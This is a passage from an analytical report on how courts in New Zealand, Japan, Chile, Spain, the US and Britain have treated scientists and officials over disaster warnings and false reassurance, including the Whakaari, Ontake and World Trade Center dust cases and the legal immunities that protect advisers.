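A judge dismissed the charge against the agency in May 2022. Hesketh Henry's *Health and Safety at Work Act* (2022), a law firm's account of the ruling, says the judge distinguished between carrying out work and the product of that work. Leading a tour across a crater is work carried out on the island, but a warning is the product of work done elsewhere, and the agency had no workers on Whakaari. WorkSafe replied that the Act already limited the duty to what was reasonably practicable, but the judge thought WorkSafe's reading would still create a general duty of public safety that Parliament had not intended. The main charge against GNS, under the same section, was also dismissed later that year.

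By this reasoning, an adviser who never goes near the danger cannot commit the offence, however misleading the advice. An outside evaluator who publishes a reassuring assessment of an AI model would be in much the same position under that section. But the ruling is about one workplace statute, and other laws may impose a duty on the same adviser.

GNS still faced a charge over the helicopter pilots who flew its scientists to the island and waited there while they worked. In May 2023 it pleaded guilty to a reduced version of the charge. The sentencing decision, *WorkSafe New Zealand v Institute of Geological Nuclear Sciences Limited* (Thomas, 2024), explains that GNS assessed the risk before each trip but had no formal process for sharing the result with the pilots. Scientists and pilots usually talked informally beforehand, and nobody kept a record. In a report on a near miss at another volcano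 in 2012, a consultant had told GNS to carry out risk assessments for its pilots.

Judge Thomas fined GNS Science NZ$54,000 for not formally giving its pilots information from its risk assessments. He started from NZ$90,000 and took off 20% for the guilty plea and 20% for the institute's safety record and co-operation. GNS Science's *Whakaari Update* stresses that the charge was unrelated to the day of the eruption, when none of its staff or pilots were on the island. According to Thomas, the assessments went far beyond what GNS told the public, so the tourists did not have this information either.

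### When everyone relies on someone else

The leaseholder, Whakaari Management, was the only defendant convicted after a trial. In 2024 the trial judge fined it a little over NZ$1 million and ordered it to pay NZ$4.88 million to victims. Moore quashed the conviction in February 2025. He found that the company had licensed others to run tours, so it did not manage or control the workplace and owed no duty under the section it was charged with. He also found that even if it had owed one, it could reasonably have relied on the public agencies instead of commissioning its own risk assessment.

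The company had good reasons to trust the agencies and the tour operator. The regional civil defence group had a legal duty to assess the island's hazards and had written a response plan. The tour operator, which carried about 80% of visitors, had passed two safety audits by WorkSafe-approved auditors. In April 2016 an eruption had swept over 95% of the tourist trail at night, when nobody was there. Officials met two days later and told the minister that the existing rules gave adequate protection. In an internal email, a WorkSafe official described the purpose of that meeting as "the need to provide reassurance to Ministers".

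But the agencies were also relying on others. The regional plan recorded that tour operators would take advice from GNS. WorkSafe let the second audit go ahead without a volcano expert because the tour operator had hired GNS as its technical adviser. The first auditor's expert had been a mountain guide with no knowledge of volcanic hazards. The emergency agency's duty officer accepted a volcanologist's remark. GNS published alert levels that described the volcano's activity and left others to decide whether to visit. There is little sign that anyone with authority asked whether it was acceptable to have dozens of tourists in the crater that week. Moore wrote that the 47 people "should never have been there" and blamed multiple systemic failures.

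An independent review also found that WorkSafe had failed to supervise the auditors or enforce registration of the helicopter tours. As the prosecutor, WorkSafe was not among the defendants.

The official summary of the ruling, Courts of New Zealand's *Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand* (2025), mentions no further appeal, though courts do not always update such summaries. The prosecution also disrupted monitoring. After WorkSafe laid the charges, Whakaari Management withdrew GNS's permission to use the island, and at the time of the 2025 judgment the institute still could not return to maintain its instruments.

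### Breach: the alert level at Mount Ontake

Mount Ontake in central Japan erupted on 27 September 2014, a Saturday in the hiking season, leaving 58 people dead and five missing. The Japan Meteorological Agency, which forecasts eruptions as well as weather, had kept the volcano at alert level 1 of 5, then labelled "normal". At level 2 it would have warned people to keep away from the crater.

Injured hikers and bereaved families sued the national government and Nagano Prefecture. The 32 plaintiffs in the appeal sought ¥376 million, about US$2.5 million, according to The Japan Times. In its full judgment, published by the Courts of Japan, the Tokyo High Court accepted that the agency owed them a duty. It held that eruption warnings exist to protect the lives of the particular people within reach of an eruption, as well as to inform the public. A Japanese forecaster can therefore owe hikers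 a duty based on its warnings alone, an argument the New Zealand judge had rejected under a different kind of law.

The prefecture had left a seismometer on the summit out of order, but the judges found that it owed hikers no duty to maintain it. The law required local governments only to make an effort to provide monitoring equipment, and installing some did not create a stricter duty.

One of the agency's written criteria for raising the alert level to 2 was 50 or more volcanic earthquakes in a day. Its instruments recorded 52 on 10 September, and the highest daily count before the eruption was 85. A note beside the criteria described them as a guide to be weighed with other data. The families argued that staff had to raise the level once a criterion was met, but both courts read the note as leaving staff some discretion.

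The courts disagreed about how the staff had used it. On 25 September, an employee pointed out that satellite measurements seemed to show the mountain swelling, a possible sign of rising pressure. The staff discussed this for 15 to 20 minutes and kept the level at 1. In July 2022, a district court ruled that the staff had breached their duty by not considering the data enough.

In October 2024, the High Court reversed that finding. According to *国家賠償請求控訴事件*, an official case summary from Japan's Ministry of Justice, the court held that a decision on the alert level is unlawful only if it was markedly unreasonable given the volcanology of the time, the purpose of the law and the nature of the job. The district court had examined both the decision and how the staff reached it. The High Court deleted the reference to the process and added that the mere length of a discussion does not matter.

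Under that test, the evidence favoured the agency:

- Ontake had produced 50 or more earthquakes in a day in 1988 and 1992 without erupting. Before its small eruption in 2007, the count had reached 164, and the eruption came about two months after that peak.
- Two measuring stations had moved 7 mm away from the summit, but the station nearest the summit had moved only 2 mm, in a direction that did not fit swelling. One of the outer stations had moved 6 mm in the same period the year before. Even after the eruption, Japan's mapping agency could not say whether the mountain had swollen.
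- On 17 September the staff had emailed outside experts to say they did not plan to raise the level unless activity changed further, and nobody objected.

The third point is weaker than it looks. One of those experts, a professor, testified that the email had made him uneasy but that he did not know enough to argue against it. The judges treated his silence as a sign that volcanologists of the time would not have predicted the eruption, but one would also expect silence from someone who is sent a conclusion and lacks the data to overturn it.

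The families made two arguments that resemble the cost-loss rule. They said the agency should have raised the alert level because it could not rule out swelling, and should have taken into account the hikers on the mountain. The judges answered that a warning has to rest on a scientific forecast, and that being unable to rule something out is not a forecast. They also held that the number of people near the crater should seldom affect the level, because alert levels already assume that someone is there.

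Under the cost-loss rule, more hikers mean a larger preventable loss, so a lower probability of eruption justifies a warning. The judges' answer makes sense if the alert level only describes the volcano and someone else weighs the consequences. At Ontake, the level served both purposes, because it also indicated when local authorities should restrict access.

### Causation: whether a warning would have helped

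The families had also lost in 2022, even though the district court agreed with them about the breach. According to The Japan Times, the court found that officials could not have introduced entry restrictions in time even if the agency had raised the level. The families had argued that hikers would have learned of the new level at the trailhead or from the mountain huts. The High Court did not need to decide this point. The Supreme Court dismissed the families' case in January 2026, according to Kyodo News' *御嶽山で火山防災の強化へ誓い* (2026), a report on a memorial ceremony at the volcano.

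Under the district court's reasoning, an adviser to a slow organisation is safer from liability than an adviser to a quick one, even if their advice is equally poor. The agency could only raise the level, and local officials had to close the paths. The slower those officials were likely to be, the harder it was to prove that the agency's mistake had killed anyone. A developer can sometimes switch off an AI model within minutes, so its advisers would find it harder to argue that a warning would have come too late.

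The Whakaari prosecution used a looser test. WorkSafe had to show only that the company's failure was a substantial or significant cause of exposing people to a risk of death or serious injury, not that any particular visitor would otherwise have lived. The company argued that consulting GNS would have changed nothing, because GNS was telling people that the risk was no higher. Moore rejected this argument, although it no longer affected the result. He reasoned that a proper consultation would probably have revealed the staff maps, with their widening exclusion zone, and that the tours might then have stopped.

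Japanese courts have been stricter when the defendant had years to prepare. In 2019, the Supreme Court let stand a high court order that the city of Ishinomaki and Miyagi Prefecture pay damages over the deaths of primary school children in the 2011 tsunami. Jiji Press' *Damages Ruling Fixed over Child Deaths in March 2011 Tsunami* (2019) calls it the first final ruling in the tsunami lawsuits to find fault with advance disaster planning. Although Ishinomaki's official hazard map had placed the school outside the expected flood zone, the high court held that the school and the education board should have questioned the map and named a safe refuge in the emergency manual.

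A Japanese school had to question the kind of official assessment that Whakaari's leaseholder could have trusted. The school was responsible for children who had no say in where they went, while the leaseholder dealt with tour companies that had agreed to manage the risk themselves. Both rulings also depend on national law, so they do not give advisers or their clients a general rule about relying on experts.

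### Reassurance on the radio: Chile's 2010 tsunami

A magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off central Chile before dawn on 27 February 2010. The navy's oceanographic service, which was responsible for tsunami warnings, made errors and gave officials unclear information. Officials issued an alert, withdrew it, and then reissued it after the waves had arrived.

In the port city of Talcahuano, Mario Ovando Garcés decided to stay home after hearing the regional governor dismiss the risk of a tsunami on local radio. The tsunami killed him 20 minutes later. In December 2013, Chile's Supreme Court held government agencies responsible for his death and awarded his dependants more than US$55,000, as Bretton and colleagues recount.

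To prove that words caused a death, families need facts like those in this claim. The governor made a specific statement, Ovando Garcés heard it, and without it he would have had a simple way to save himself. In contrast, the L'Aquila families had to account for the five days between the broadcast and the earthquake. Because the Chilean family also sued the state, they did not have to establish whether the navy's poor information or the governor's remark was more to blame.

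Prosecutors did have to blame individuals. They pursued seven officials, including Carmen Fernández, the former head of the national emergency office, and Patricio Rosende, a former deputy interior minister, for involuntary manslaughter and lesser offences. The case ended in 2016 without a trial, so no criminal court decided whether any of the officials was guilty. A judge approved a conditional suspension, in which defendants accept certain conditions and the prosecution then lapses. The remaining defendants agreed to pay compensation to victims' families.

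### Who had to act: the Valencia floods

On 29 October 2024, torrential rain flooded towns around the Spanish city of Valencia and killed 228 people. Nuria Ruiz, an investigating judge in nearby Catarroja, is examining possible homicide and injury through gross negligence. The suspects are accused of failing to act, and Spanish law treats a failure to act as homicide only if the person was a *guarantor*, someone with a legal duty to prevent the harm. Much of the case has therefore been about who was a guarantor.

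The judge has focused on people who had the power to order protective measures. In March 2025 she accepted a victims' association's complaint against Salomé Pradas, the former regional minister in charge of emergencies, and Emilio Argüeso, the former head of the regional emergency agency. She decided to question Argüeso because of his "organisational and therefore decision-making" importance, according to Crónica Económica. She rejected the same complaint against three other emergency officials and the president of the river authority. She also rejected a complaint against the central government's delegate in the region because civil protection is a regional power, according to Ara's *A judge rejects a complaint against the Spanish government delegate*.

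The region's president at the time, Carlos Mazón, now sits in the regional parliament, and only the regional high court can investigate him. In March 2026 that court unanimously refused to do so. El Cronista's *El Tribunal Superior valenciano rechaza investigar a Mazón* reports that the judges found he was not a guarantor, so he could not have committed homicide by omission. The court later dismissed appeals against its decision, according to Diari Valencia's *TSJCV Confirms Non-Investigation of Former President for DANA and Upholds Immunity*. Mazón has nevertheless joined the case as a kind of potential suspect, according to Marco (2026), in *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat*. Mazón escaped investigation while a minister under him did not because the test is who held the specific duty, and seniority alone does not create one.

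The forecasters are not suspects. The state weather agency, Aemet, had issued red warnings, its highest level. According to a timeline by Spain's environment ministry, MITECO (2024), the agency's spokesman posted a video at 12:27 explaining that these meant extreme danger. The river authority also warned the region late that morning that the flow in the Poyo ravine was rising. The ministry is responsible for both bodies, so it has an interest in showing that they did their jobs.

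In July 2025 the judge similarly found that the weather agency had given the region's emergency centre exact rainfall data in real time and that the river authority had also provided enough information, according to Ara's *The DANA judge amends a Civil Guard report* (2025). She rejected some accusers' claim that the river authority had caused an information "blackout". She also called a 220-page police report on the day's failures erroneous and incomplete, and said that only a court may judge who was negligent or who was a guarantor.

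The defence disputes her view of the river authority. Pradas's lawyers asked the judge to close the case, arguing that the emergency committee had no data on the Poyo ravine and that nobody could have foreseen the flood. Particle News' *Pradas Seeks Dismissal of DANA Case After CHJ Chief's Testimony* reports that they relied on evidence from the river authority's president, who acknowledged widespread sensor failures and said he had not sensed the real danger. If that is right, there was a failure in estimating the danger as well as in deciding what to do. Officials acting at six in the evening also need more information than a midday warning about the ravine gives them.

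In October 2026 the judge saw clear signs that Pradas and Argüeso could have prevented the deaths in La Torre, a district of Valencia, according to RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026). She criticised their ignorance of their own powers and the wording of the region's mobile phone alert, which arrived after eight in the evening and told people to avoid travelling. She held that an instruction to go to the upper floors could have saved lives, according to Barrionuevo (2026), in *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso*. These are an investigating judge's findings, and nobody has yet stood trial.

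RTVE's *Imputado un exalto cargo de la Generalitat por la manipulación del audio* (2026) reports on a separate case. In July 2026, a court in the town of Llíria placed a former senior regional official under investigation over the doctoring of a recorded call between the emergency line and staff at the weather agency Aemet on the day of the flood. Whatever the court decides, the case gives advisers a reason to keep their own complete record of what they told officials and when.

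### Who faced the courts, and for what

| Case | Who had to answer | For what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whakaari, prosecution** | 13 defendants: companies, public bodies and three directors | Exposing people to risk through work | Charge against the emergency agency dismissed; GNS fined over its pilots; leaseholder's conviction quashed |
| **Ontake, civil claim** | The Japanese state and Nagano Prefecture | Keeping the alert level at 1; leaving a seismometer broken | Claim failed |
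| **Ishinomaki school, civil claim** | The city and Miyagi Prefecture | Poor evacuation planning | Damages |
| **Chile, civil claim** | State agencies | A death after officials dispelled the tsunami risk | Compensation |
| **Chile, prosecution** | Seven officials | Deaths after the failed tsunami warning | Ended without a trial |
| **Valencia, criminal investigation** | Mainly two former regional officials | A late and badly worded alert | Continuing |

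The civil claims in these cases were against public bodies, which can pay damages. The criminal cases in Chile and Spain were against individuals, as in the L'Aquila trial, while New Zealand's safety law let a regulator prosecute organisations as well as individuals.

None of the cases in the table ended with a scientist being punished simply for estimating a probability wrongly. Officials and agencies lost cases over how the information was used afterwards. GNS did not formally pass it to the pilots, a Chilean governor gave false reassurance on the radio, and a Japanese school's manual named no proper refuge. In the Ontake case, the courts came closest to punishing an estimate, but the High Court gave the forecasters wide discretion.

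Older cases fit this pattern. Bretton and colleagues describe the inquest into 19 deaths in the 1997 eruption on Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean. The jury attributed all the deaths to the volcano but found that the authorities had contributed to nine of them by failing to provide safe land for farmers they had moved out of the danger zone. In *Budayeva and others v Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for deaths in a mudslide. The authorities had known about the danger but had not repaired a damaged protective dam or set up a working warning system.

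The pattern comes from a few well-known disasters, and it leaves out complaints that prosecutors dropped and claims that families settled or never brought. It also reflects which mistakes left evidence. Broadcasts are recorded and missing repairs show up in paperwork, but a poor estimate made in a meeting may leave no record. At Ontake, the families could challenge the discussion on 25 September only because the charts that the agency's staff showed there survived.

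### Standards written after the disaster

In each of these cases, a judge had to decide what a competent adviser or official would have done. Bretton and colleagues use the term *standard equivocality* for the lack of a recognised standard, which mattered so much at L'Aquila. They trace it to how legislators write safety laws. Some duties require a task, such as monitoring a volcano or preparing a plan, while others set a goal, such as keeping people reasonably safe. Neither kind usually specifies which measures will be enough.

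Regulators of food and factories issue codes of practice and official guidance on what counts as adequate work. Bretton and colleagues found nothing comparable for volcanic hazards, so a volcanologist learns whether their work was adequate only after a disaster, when the outcome is known.

Judges have taken different approaches when no clear standard existed. In sentencing GNS, Judge Thomas acknowledged that no industry standard covered sharing risk assessments with hired pilots, but considered protecting contractors too fundamental to need one. The Tokyo judges asked what volcanologists generally believed in 2014. They refused to use an expert's answers against the agency, partly because they could not tell whether he was describing what was known before the eruption or what was learned from it. The L'Aquila trial judge instead set a demanding standard of his own.

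After the Ontake eruption, the Meteorological Agency deleted the note that had made its criteria only a guide, so meeting any one of them now raises the alert level automatically. The families argued that this change showed the criteria had always been meant to work that way. The High Court said the agency had made the change because of what it learned from the eruption, and judged the staff by the old text.

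The new rule protects forecasters who raise the level at 50 earthquakes, because they can cite its text, but those who hesitate can no longer use discretion as a defence. The rule will also produce more false alarms. In 1988 and 1992 it would have required forecasters to raise the level on a volcano that did not erupt, and each time local officials would have had to consider closing the paths.

Bretton and colleagues recommend that scientists develop standards through checklists based on the decisions that civil protection authorities and people at risk have to make. At Whakaari, such a checklist might have included checking whether the tour companies had seen the same exclusion map as the institute's own staff.

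## Fear of blame and the legal protections for advisers

Courts have seldom punished scientists for a wrong estimate, but advisers who watch colleagues stand trial may still change their advice or stop giving it. Governments offer advisers legal protection partly to prevent this. Every protection has gaps, and the strongest can leave people who relied on bad advice with nobody to sue.

### What fear does to advice

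The day after the L'Aquila verdict in October 2012, Luciano Maiani resigned as head of the Major Risks Commission, whose former members the court had just convicted. Maiani, a physicist and former head of the CERN laboratory in Geneva, called the verdict "the end of scientists giving consultations to the state", RNZ reported. According to *Italy disaster experts quit over quake trial* (2012), two other members and a senior official at the Department of Civil Protection also resigned. The Los Angeles Times' *5 Italian officials quit in protest over convictions tied to quake warning* (2012) reported five resignations in total.

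The commission suspended its resignations about a week later. According to PreventionWeb's *Italian scientists suspend resignation over quake ruling*, Maiani credited an encouraging signal from the prime minister's office. The resignations were a protest that ended once the government responded, so they are weak evidence of how fear affects the advice scientists give.

An alarm three months later is more informative. Small tremors had shaken the Garfagnana, a valley in Tuscany, for a week. At 21:00 on 31 January 2013 the Department of Civil Protection warned the mayor of Castelnuovo di Garfagnana that strong ones might follow, according to a timeline in barganews (2013). At 22:19 the mayor advised residents on Twitter to sleep away from home, and he then decided to evacuate the historic centre. Twenty minutes after the tweet, the mayor of nearby Barga invited people in tall or weak buildings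 to leave. Thousands of people were advised to sleep in cars or school shelters, and hospitals and care homes moved their patients out, but no strong earthquake followed.

Franco Gabrielli, the head of civil protection, called the alarm "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence" in the BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* (2013). His spokeswoman, Francesca Maffini, said that scientists who put the risk between zero and 40% would now report 40%, even if they thought it was closer to zero. But her department had passed the warning on, so it had a reason to blame the scientists. Stefano Gresta, who ran the national geophysics institute, thought the message had gone wrong as it passed between levels of government.

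Fear of prosecution can't be the whole explanation, because there had been a similar alert in the same valley long before L'Aquila. In January 1985 a televised alert sent residents out of their homes. No earthquake followed, and the civil protection service faced accusations of causing a false alarm, an offence in Italy. Blitz Quotidiano (2013) suggested that the L'Aquila verdict had made a false alarm the easier accusation to face. On that view, officials had always feared blame, but the verdict made them fear failing to warn more than raising a false alarm.

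The alarm may even have been sensible for most people. If a night in a car costs €10 per person and a life is valued at €1 million, the cost-loss rule favours sleeping outside whenever it removes a risk of death above 1 in 100,000. Moving hospital patients costs far more and can kill them, as it did at Fukushima. An official can make these two decisions separately only if the estimate is honest. A scientist who reports 40% while believing 5% has in effect made both decisions without the official's knowledge.

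New Zealand's scientists raised similar fears in December 2020, after WorkSafe charged GNS Science over the Whakaari eruption. In 1News' *Experts fear charging GNS Science could have silencing effect* (2020), Troy Baisden, president of the New Zealand Association of Scientists, said scientists wanted to know that they could do their job. RNZ's *Scientists alarmed over Worksafe's GNS Science Whakaari charges* (2020) reported his warning of a "cone of silence" while the case lasted. It also described the L'Aquila scientists as having been jailed, though none of them went to prison for their advice, which suggests that the story of their punishment had spread further than news of their acquittal.

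All this evidence comes from people with a stake in the argument. There seems to be no survey comparing how hazard scientists advised before and after a prosecution, so the best numbers come from medicine. In 2005 David Studdert and colleagues published a survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties that patients often sue. Of these doctors, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests, and 42% said they had restricted their work in the previous three years, for example by avoiding patients with complicated problems.

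Doctors may not behave the way they say they do in a survey. American soldiers can't sue military doctors, but their families can, and Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) used this difference to measure how doctors behave. They estimated that immunity from lawsuits cut spending on soldiers' hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to their health. Fear of being sued therefore changes professional judgment, though by less than the survey suggests. An adviser in an emergency makes fewer decisions than a doctor, and they are more public, so the effect on advisers could be larger.

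### Shifting blame, following the book and refusing to advise

The political scientist Christopher Hood has catalogued how officials protect themselves from blame. Bretton and colleagues apply three of his strategies to people who advise on natural hazards. An adviser can shift blame to someone else, follow a written protocol so closely that nobody can fault them personally, or refuse to do work that attracts blame.

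Scientists on Montserrat seem to have used the first two strategies. Their reports as an official advisory committee carried a disclaimer that the government was responsible for its own decisions. Bretton and colleagues cite researchers who think the scientists made their advice more formal largely to gain legal protection. After the Garfagnana alarm, the civil protection authorities likewise stressed that it was the mayors who had decided to evacuate. Maiani's resignation is an example of the third strategy, as is the doctors' avoidance of complicated patients.

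Disclaimers, protocols and refusals to advise are not always ways of evading responsibility. It depends on whether the decision-maker still gets the information. The Montserrat disclaimer accurately described who decided what, and a disclaimer at L'Aquila might have prevented some of the confusion. A protocol does harm when it keeps an adviser from mentioning something it left out. Refusing to advise is honest if the person lacks the expertise.

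Refusing to give advice may not protect an institute from liability. Pundit's *The Kafkaesque nature of the WorkSafe charges against GNS Science* (2020), a legal commentary, argued that an institute might breach its safety duties if it stopped issuing information, while anything it did publish could later prove inadequate. The commentary expected institutes to respond by routinely overstating risk, much as doctors order too many tests. A week after the L'Aquila verdict, British commentators were already repeating the statistician David Spiegelhalter's warning about "defensive science". He feared the opposite, that scientists would make only "bland things that never actually drew one conclusion or another", as quoted in Environmental Geography Blog's *The L’Aquila and Legal Protection for Scientists* (2012). Either response would leave officials knowing less about the risk than the scientists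 do.

### The case for scrutiny

Shane Cronin, a volcanologist at the University of Auckland, disagreed with many of his colleagues about the Whakaari charges. *Why scientists should welcome charges against GNS over Whakaari* (Cronin, 2020) argued that victims' families were entitled to have hard questions asked about whether scientists had done their best. Cronin wanted the criticism to push volcanologists to adopt new forecasting methods sooner. He wrote that, with hindsight, the chance of an eruption had been 10% over 48 hours, and that nobody would have visited had they known.

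Cronin also complained that fear of liability delays new methods and that institutions sanitise scientific advice. He wanted scrutiny without blame, which a criminal prosecution is badly suited to provide. Pundit's commentary noted that WorkSafe had refused to release its investigation reports to those it had charged until the legal process ended, so GNS, which was still issuing alert levels for other volcanoes, couldn't tell whether WorkSafe thought it should do anything differently.

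Some evidence supports Cronin. The L'Aquila trial led volcanologists to broaden their professional guidelines, and Japan's forecasters rewrote their alert criteria after Mount Ontake. Bretton and colleagues urge scientists to treat the prospect of being examined as a reason to manage hazards better, rather than merely manage their own exposure. They admit that this is hard without a standard for what "better" means.

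An investigation doesn't have to be a prosecution. The European Court of Human Rights requires states to investigate deaths from natural hazards and identify officials' errors, but civil remedies can be enough to satisfy the court where nobody meant to cause harm. The evidence on military doctors also suggests that professionals don't become careless just because patients can't sue, although those doctors still answered to their superiors.

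### How US law shields federal staff

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence, with large exceptions. The most important exception covers *discretionary functions*, meaning choices that the law leaves to an official's judgment. The exception applies even if the official abused that discretion.

The Supreme Court explained the limits in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). A baby had caught polio from a vaccine, and his family alleged that federal officials had licensed it without receiving the safety data their own rules required. Courts ask whether the official had a choice and, if so, whether it was the kind of choice that involves public policy. Officials have no choice about a mandatory step, so the family could sue. A written protocol therefore protects federal staff who follow it but can expose the government to lawsuits when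 they don't.

In 1980, a storm off Massachusetts killed several men on fishing boats whose crews had relied on a calmer forecast. A federal weather buoy in the area had been broken for months. A trial judge ordered the government to compensate three families, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 1986 because maintaining buoys was at the government's discretion. The policy analyst Roger Pielke Jr. thinks such precedents would protect scientific forecasters generally, according to KQED's *What Can We Learn from the Italian Earthquake Trial?* (2014).

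A separate exception bars claims arising from misrepresentation, and the courts apply it to careless statements as well as lies. Because an adviser's work consists of making statements, this exception may matter more to advisers than the one for discretionary decisions.

A 1988 law usually called the Westfall Act also protects individual federal employees. When someone sues an employee for negligence, the attorney general can certify that the employee was doing their job at the time. The United States then replaces the employee as the defendant. The employee stays protected even if one of the exceptions defeats the claim against the government. The law doesn't protect employees from criminal charges or from claims that they violated the Constitution, and it generally doesn't cover contractors.

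### The air near the World Trade Center

The collapse of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 covered Lower Manhattan in dust containing asbestos, lead, glass fibres and concrete. On 18 September Christine Todd Whitman, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said she was glad to reassure New Yorkers that their air was safe to breathe.

The EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, found in *EPA's Response to the World Trade Center Collapse* (2003) that the agency did not have enough data to make that blanket claim. Air results for dioxin and for PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, arrived only on 28 September. The EPA started measuring fine particles on 21 September and had no results until 4 October. The laboratory could not analyse 24 of the first 69 air samples for asbestos because dust had clogged the filters.

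More than a quarter of the dust samples contained over 1% asbestos, the threshold the EPA was using. The 1% figure, which was never a safety standard, came from demolition rules and reflected the smallest amount that one microscope method could detect.

EPA regional officials later told the watchdog that Whitman's statement referred only to asbestos outdoors and to its long-term effects on healthy adults in the general public. Apart from warnings for rescue and clean-up workers, the press releases generally omitted these limits. A resident with asthma who was about to clean a dusty flat could not tell from the releases that "safe" did not apply to them.

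The White House Council on Environmental Quality reviewed the EPA's press releases, and the agency accepted every change the council suggested to the 16 September release. A draft had reported higher levels of asbestos in dust on Water Street and raised concern for people returning to offices there. The published version called the air "not a cause for public concern". The official who ran the EPA's press office said, "I did not feel like it was my press release." Whitman's chief of staff told the watchdog that the wish to reopen Wall Street was one consideration, and that final approval came from the White House.

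The watchdog found no attempt to hide the monitoring data, which the EPA put on its website. A later EPA draft study concluded that after the first few days the outdoor air was unlikely to have harmed the general population. Whitman's statement was still false reassurance, because it should be judged by the evidence she had on 18 September. An official in New York spoke before the laboratory had finished its work, much as an official at L'Aquila spoke for the scientists before they met.

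Two groups sued Whitman personally. An ordinary negligence claim would have become a claim against the government, and the exceptions would probably have defeated it. Both groups argued instead that she had violated their constitutional right not to be endangered by the state.

Workers from the World Trade Center site were the first to lose their case against federal officials. According to FindLaw's *Lombardi v. Whitman* (2007), officials who have to reconcile competing duties in a disaster are liable under the Constitution only if they intended to cause harm, and deliberate indifference isn't enough.

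Residents, students and office workers initially did better in court. In 2006 the trial judge refused Whitman *qualified immunity*, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. According to ELR's *Benzman v. Whitman*, the judge reasoned that no reasonable person would have thought it lawful to tell thousands of people it was safe to return while knowing of the long-term risk.

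The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed this ruling in *Benzman v. Whitman* (2008). The judges noted that no court had held an official liable on this basis for press releases or public statements, and they left it to Congress to create such a remedy. They also found that Whitman's conduct did not meet the constitutional test of "shocking the conscience", because nobody alleged that she had meant to hurt anyone.

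Two other parts of the judges' reasoning could affect how agencies behave. The judges counted the White House's guidance among the competing considerations Whitman had to weigh, so the political pressure that distorted the message also helped to defend it in court. The residents had evidence that EPA staff knew of the dangers, but none that Whitman did. Under this rule, an agency head who is never told of dangers is safer from liability than one who asks about them.

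The residents had also relied on a federal regulation under which giving the public prompt, accurate information after an incident is "imperative". The judges held that the regulation as a whole described what agencies should do and imposed no specific duty that a court could enforce. They accepted that the EPA's performance was flawed, but wrote that "legal remedies are not always available" for such failures. In 2010, Congress provided a different remedy by passing a law that funded medical care and compensation for responders and for people who had lived or worked nearby.

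### Protection written for emergencies

California has the clearest immunity for a scientific warning. Under the section reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*, the governor may announce that an earthquake or volcanic prediction is scientifically valid. The state and its employees are not liable for injuries that result from issuing or not issuing the warning. The immunity also covers their mistakes in gathering and evaluating the facts. Legislators wrote that they wanted agencies to act responsibly "without fear of consequent financial liabilities".

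Because the law covers both silence and false alarms, it gives scientists no legal reason to prefer either mistake. According to Public.Law's *Government Code section 8657*, members of the state's earthquake prediction council have the same immunities as state employees. Anyone who presents a prediction to the council also has these immunities until it decides whether the prediction is valid. Giampaolo Giuliani could have presented his radon measurements to such a council without risking a lawsuit over the presentation. However, these rules deal with civil liability and might not cover an informal television interview.

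The protection from claims in New Zealand's emergency law depends on an official declaration. Section 110 of the current Act, quoted by Civil Defence (2003), bars claims for damages over losses due to a state of emergency, provided the person was carrying out functions under the Act. It does not cover bad faith or gross negligence. But scientists usually give their most important advice before anyone declares an emergency, as GNS did at Whakaari. The section also offers no defence to a criminal charge, and since the state accident scheme already bars most injury claims, it mainly protects against claims over property.

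A replacement bill would fill part of this gap by extending protection to people with functions under it who believe an emergency is imminent and take precautions to limit its effects. Civil Defence's *Emergency Management Bill* says that a parliamentary committee returned the bill to the House on 5 June 2026 and that the government intended to pass it that term. Civil Defence's *Emergency management powers* (2026) says the bill differs from the current Act on civil liability, among other subjects. Engineering New Zealand, the engineers' professional body, still counted liability protection among the practical gaps.

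The bill's wording favours people who take precautions. It protects an official who closes a volcano early and turns out to be wrong, but not a scientist who advises that it can stay open, because that scientist has taken no precaution. Legislators might defend that difference because false reassurance can do harm. But under the incentives Maffini described, it would also encourage scientists to report the top of the range.

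The US law for public-health emergencies gives advisers the strongest protection. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 lets the health secretary declare that a disease or other health threat justifies immunity for those who make, distribute or give certain vaccines, drugs and devices. The immunity also covers anyone who has "supplied technical or scientific advice or assistance" to a programme for using these products. It applies under both federal and state law. The one exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which a claimant must prove by clear and convincing evidence in a single federal court in Washington.

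In exchange, a federal fund compensates people whom the products seriously injure. This bargain is right in principle because victims can be paid without anyone having to blame advisers. However, the fund has rejected most of the Covid-19 claims it has decided. The arrangement also covers only the medical products named in a declaration, so advice on school closures or on whether the air is safe to breathe gets no protection.

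### British promises, and what to settle first

Britain relies more on ordinary negligence law and indemnities. After the L'Aquila verdict, government lawyers concluded in the Government Office for Science's *Scientific advice to government* that honest and reasonably competent advisers had nothing to fear from the law of negligence. Claimants usually sue the employer, and a court will ask whether the adviser and the person harmed had a sufficiently close relationship.

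A British research body tested well water in Bangladesh for most of the relevant poisons but not arsenic, and a man who became ill from arsenic sued. In 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the body owed him no duty because it neither controlled the water supply nor was responsible for it. But in an earlier case, an aviation body that had certified an aircraft as airworthy was liable to someone injured when it crashed. The closer advisers come to controlling whether the dangerous thing goes ahead, the more likely they are to owe a duty.

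The criminal law gives advisers less protection. Advice so careless that a jury considers it criminal can lead to a manslaughter conviction, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Employees and self-employed people also have personal duties under health and safety law, and a self-employed adviser can go to prison in the most serious cases. The government is immune from prosecution under that law, so an official could be charged over their advice even though their department could not.

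The government promises to cover the personal civil liability of members of official committees, but the wording varies. Some versions protect everyone who acts honestly and in good faith, unless they were reckless. Others protect only members who acted "without negligence", which gives very little protection, because the members who most need an indemnity are those a court has found negligent. The government's lawyers tell advisers to find out exactly what their indemnity covers, and tell the self-employed to buy insurance.

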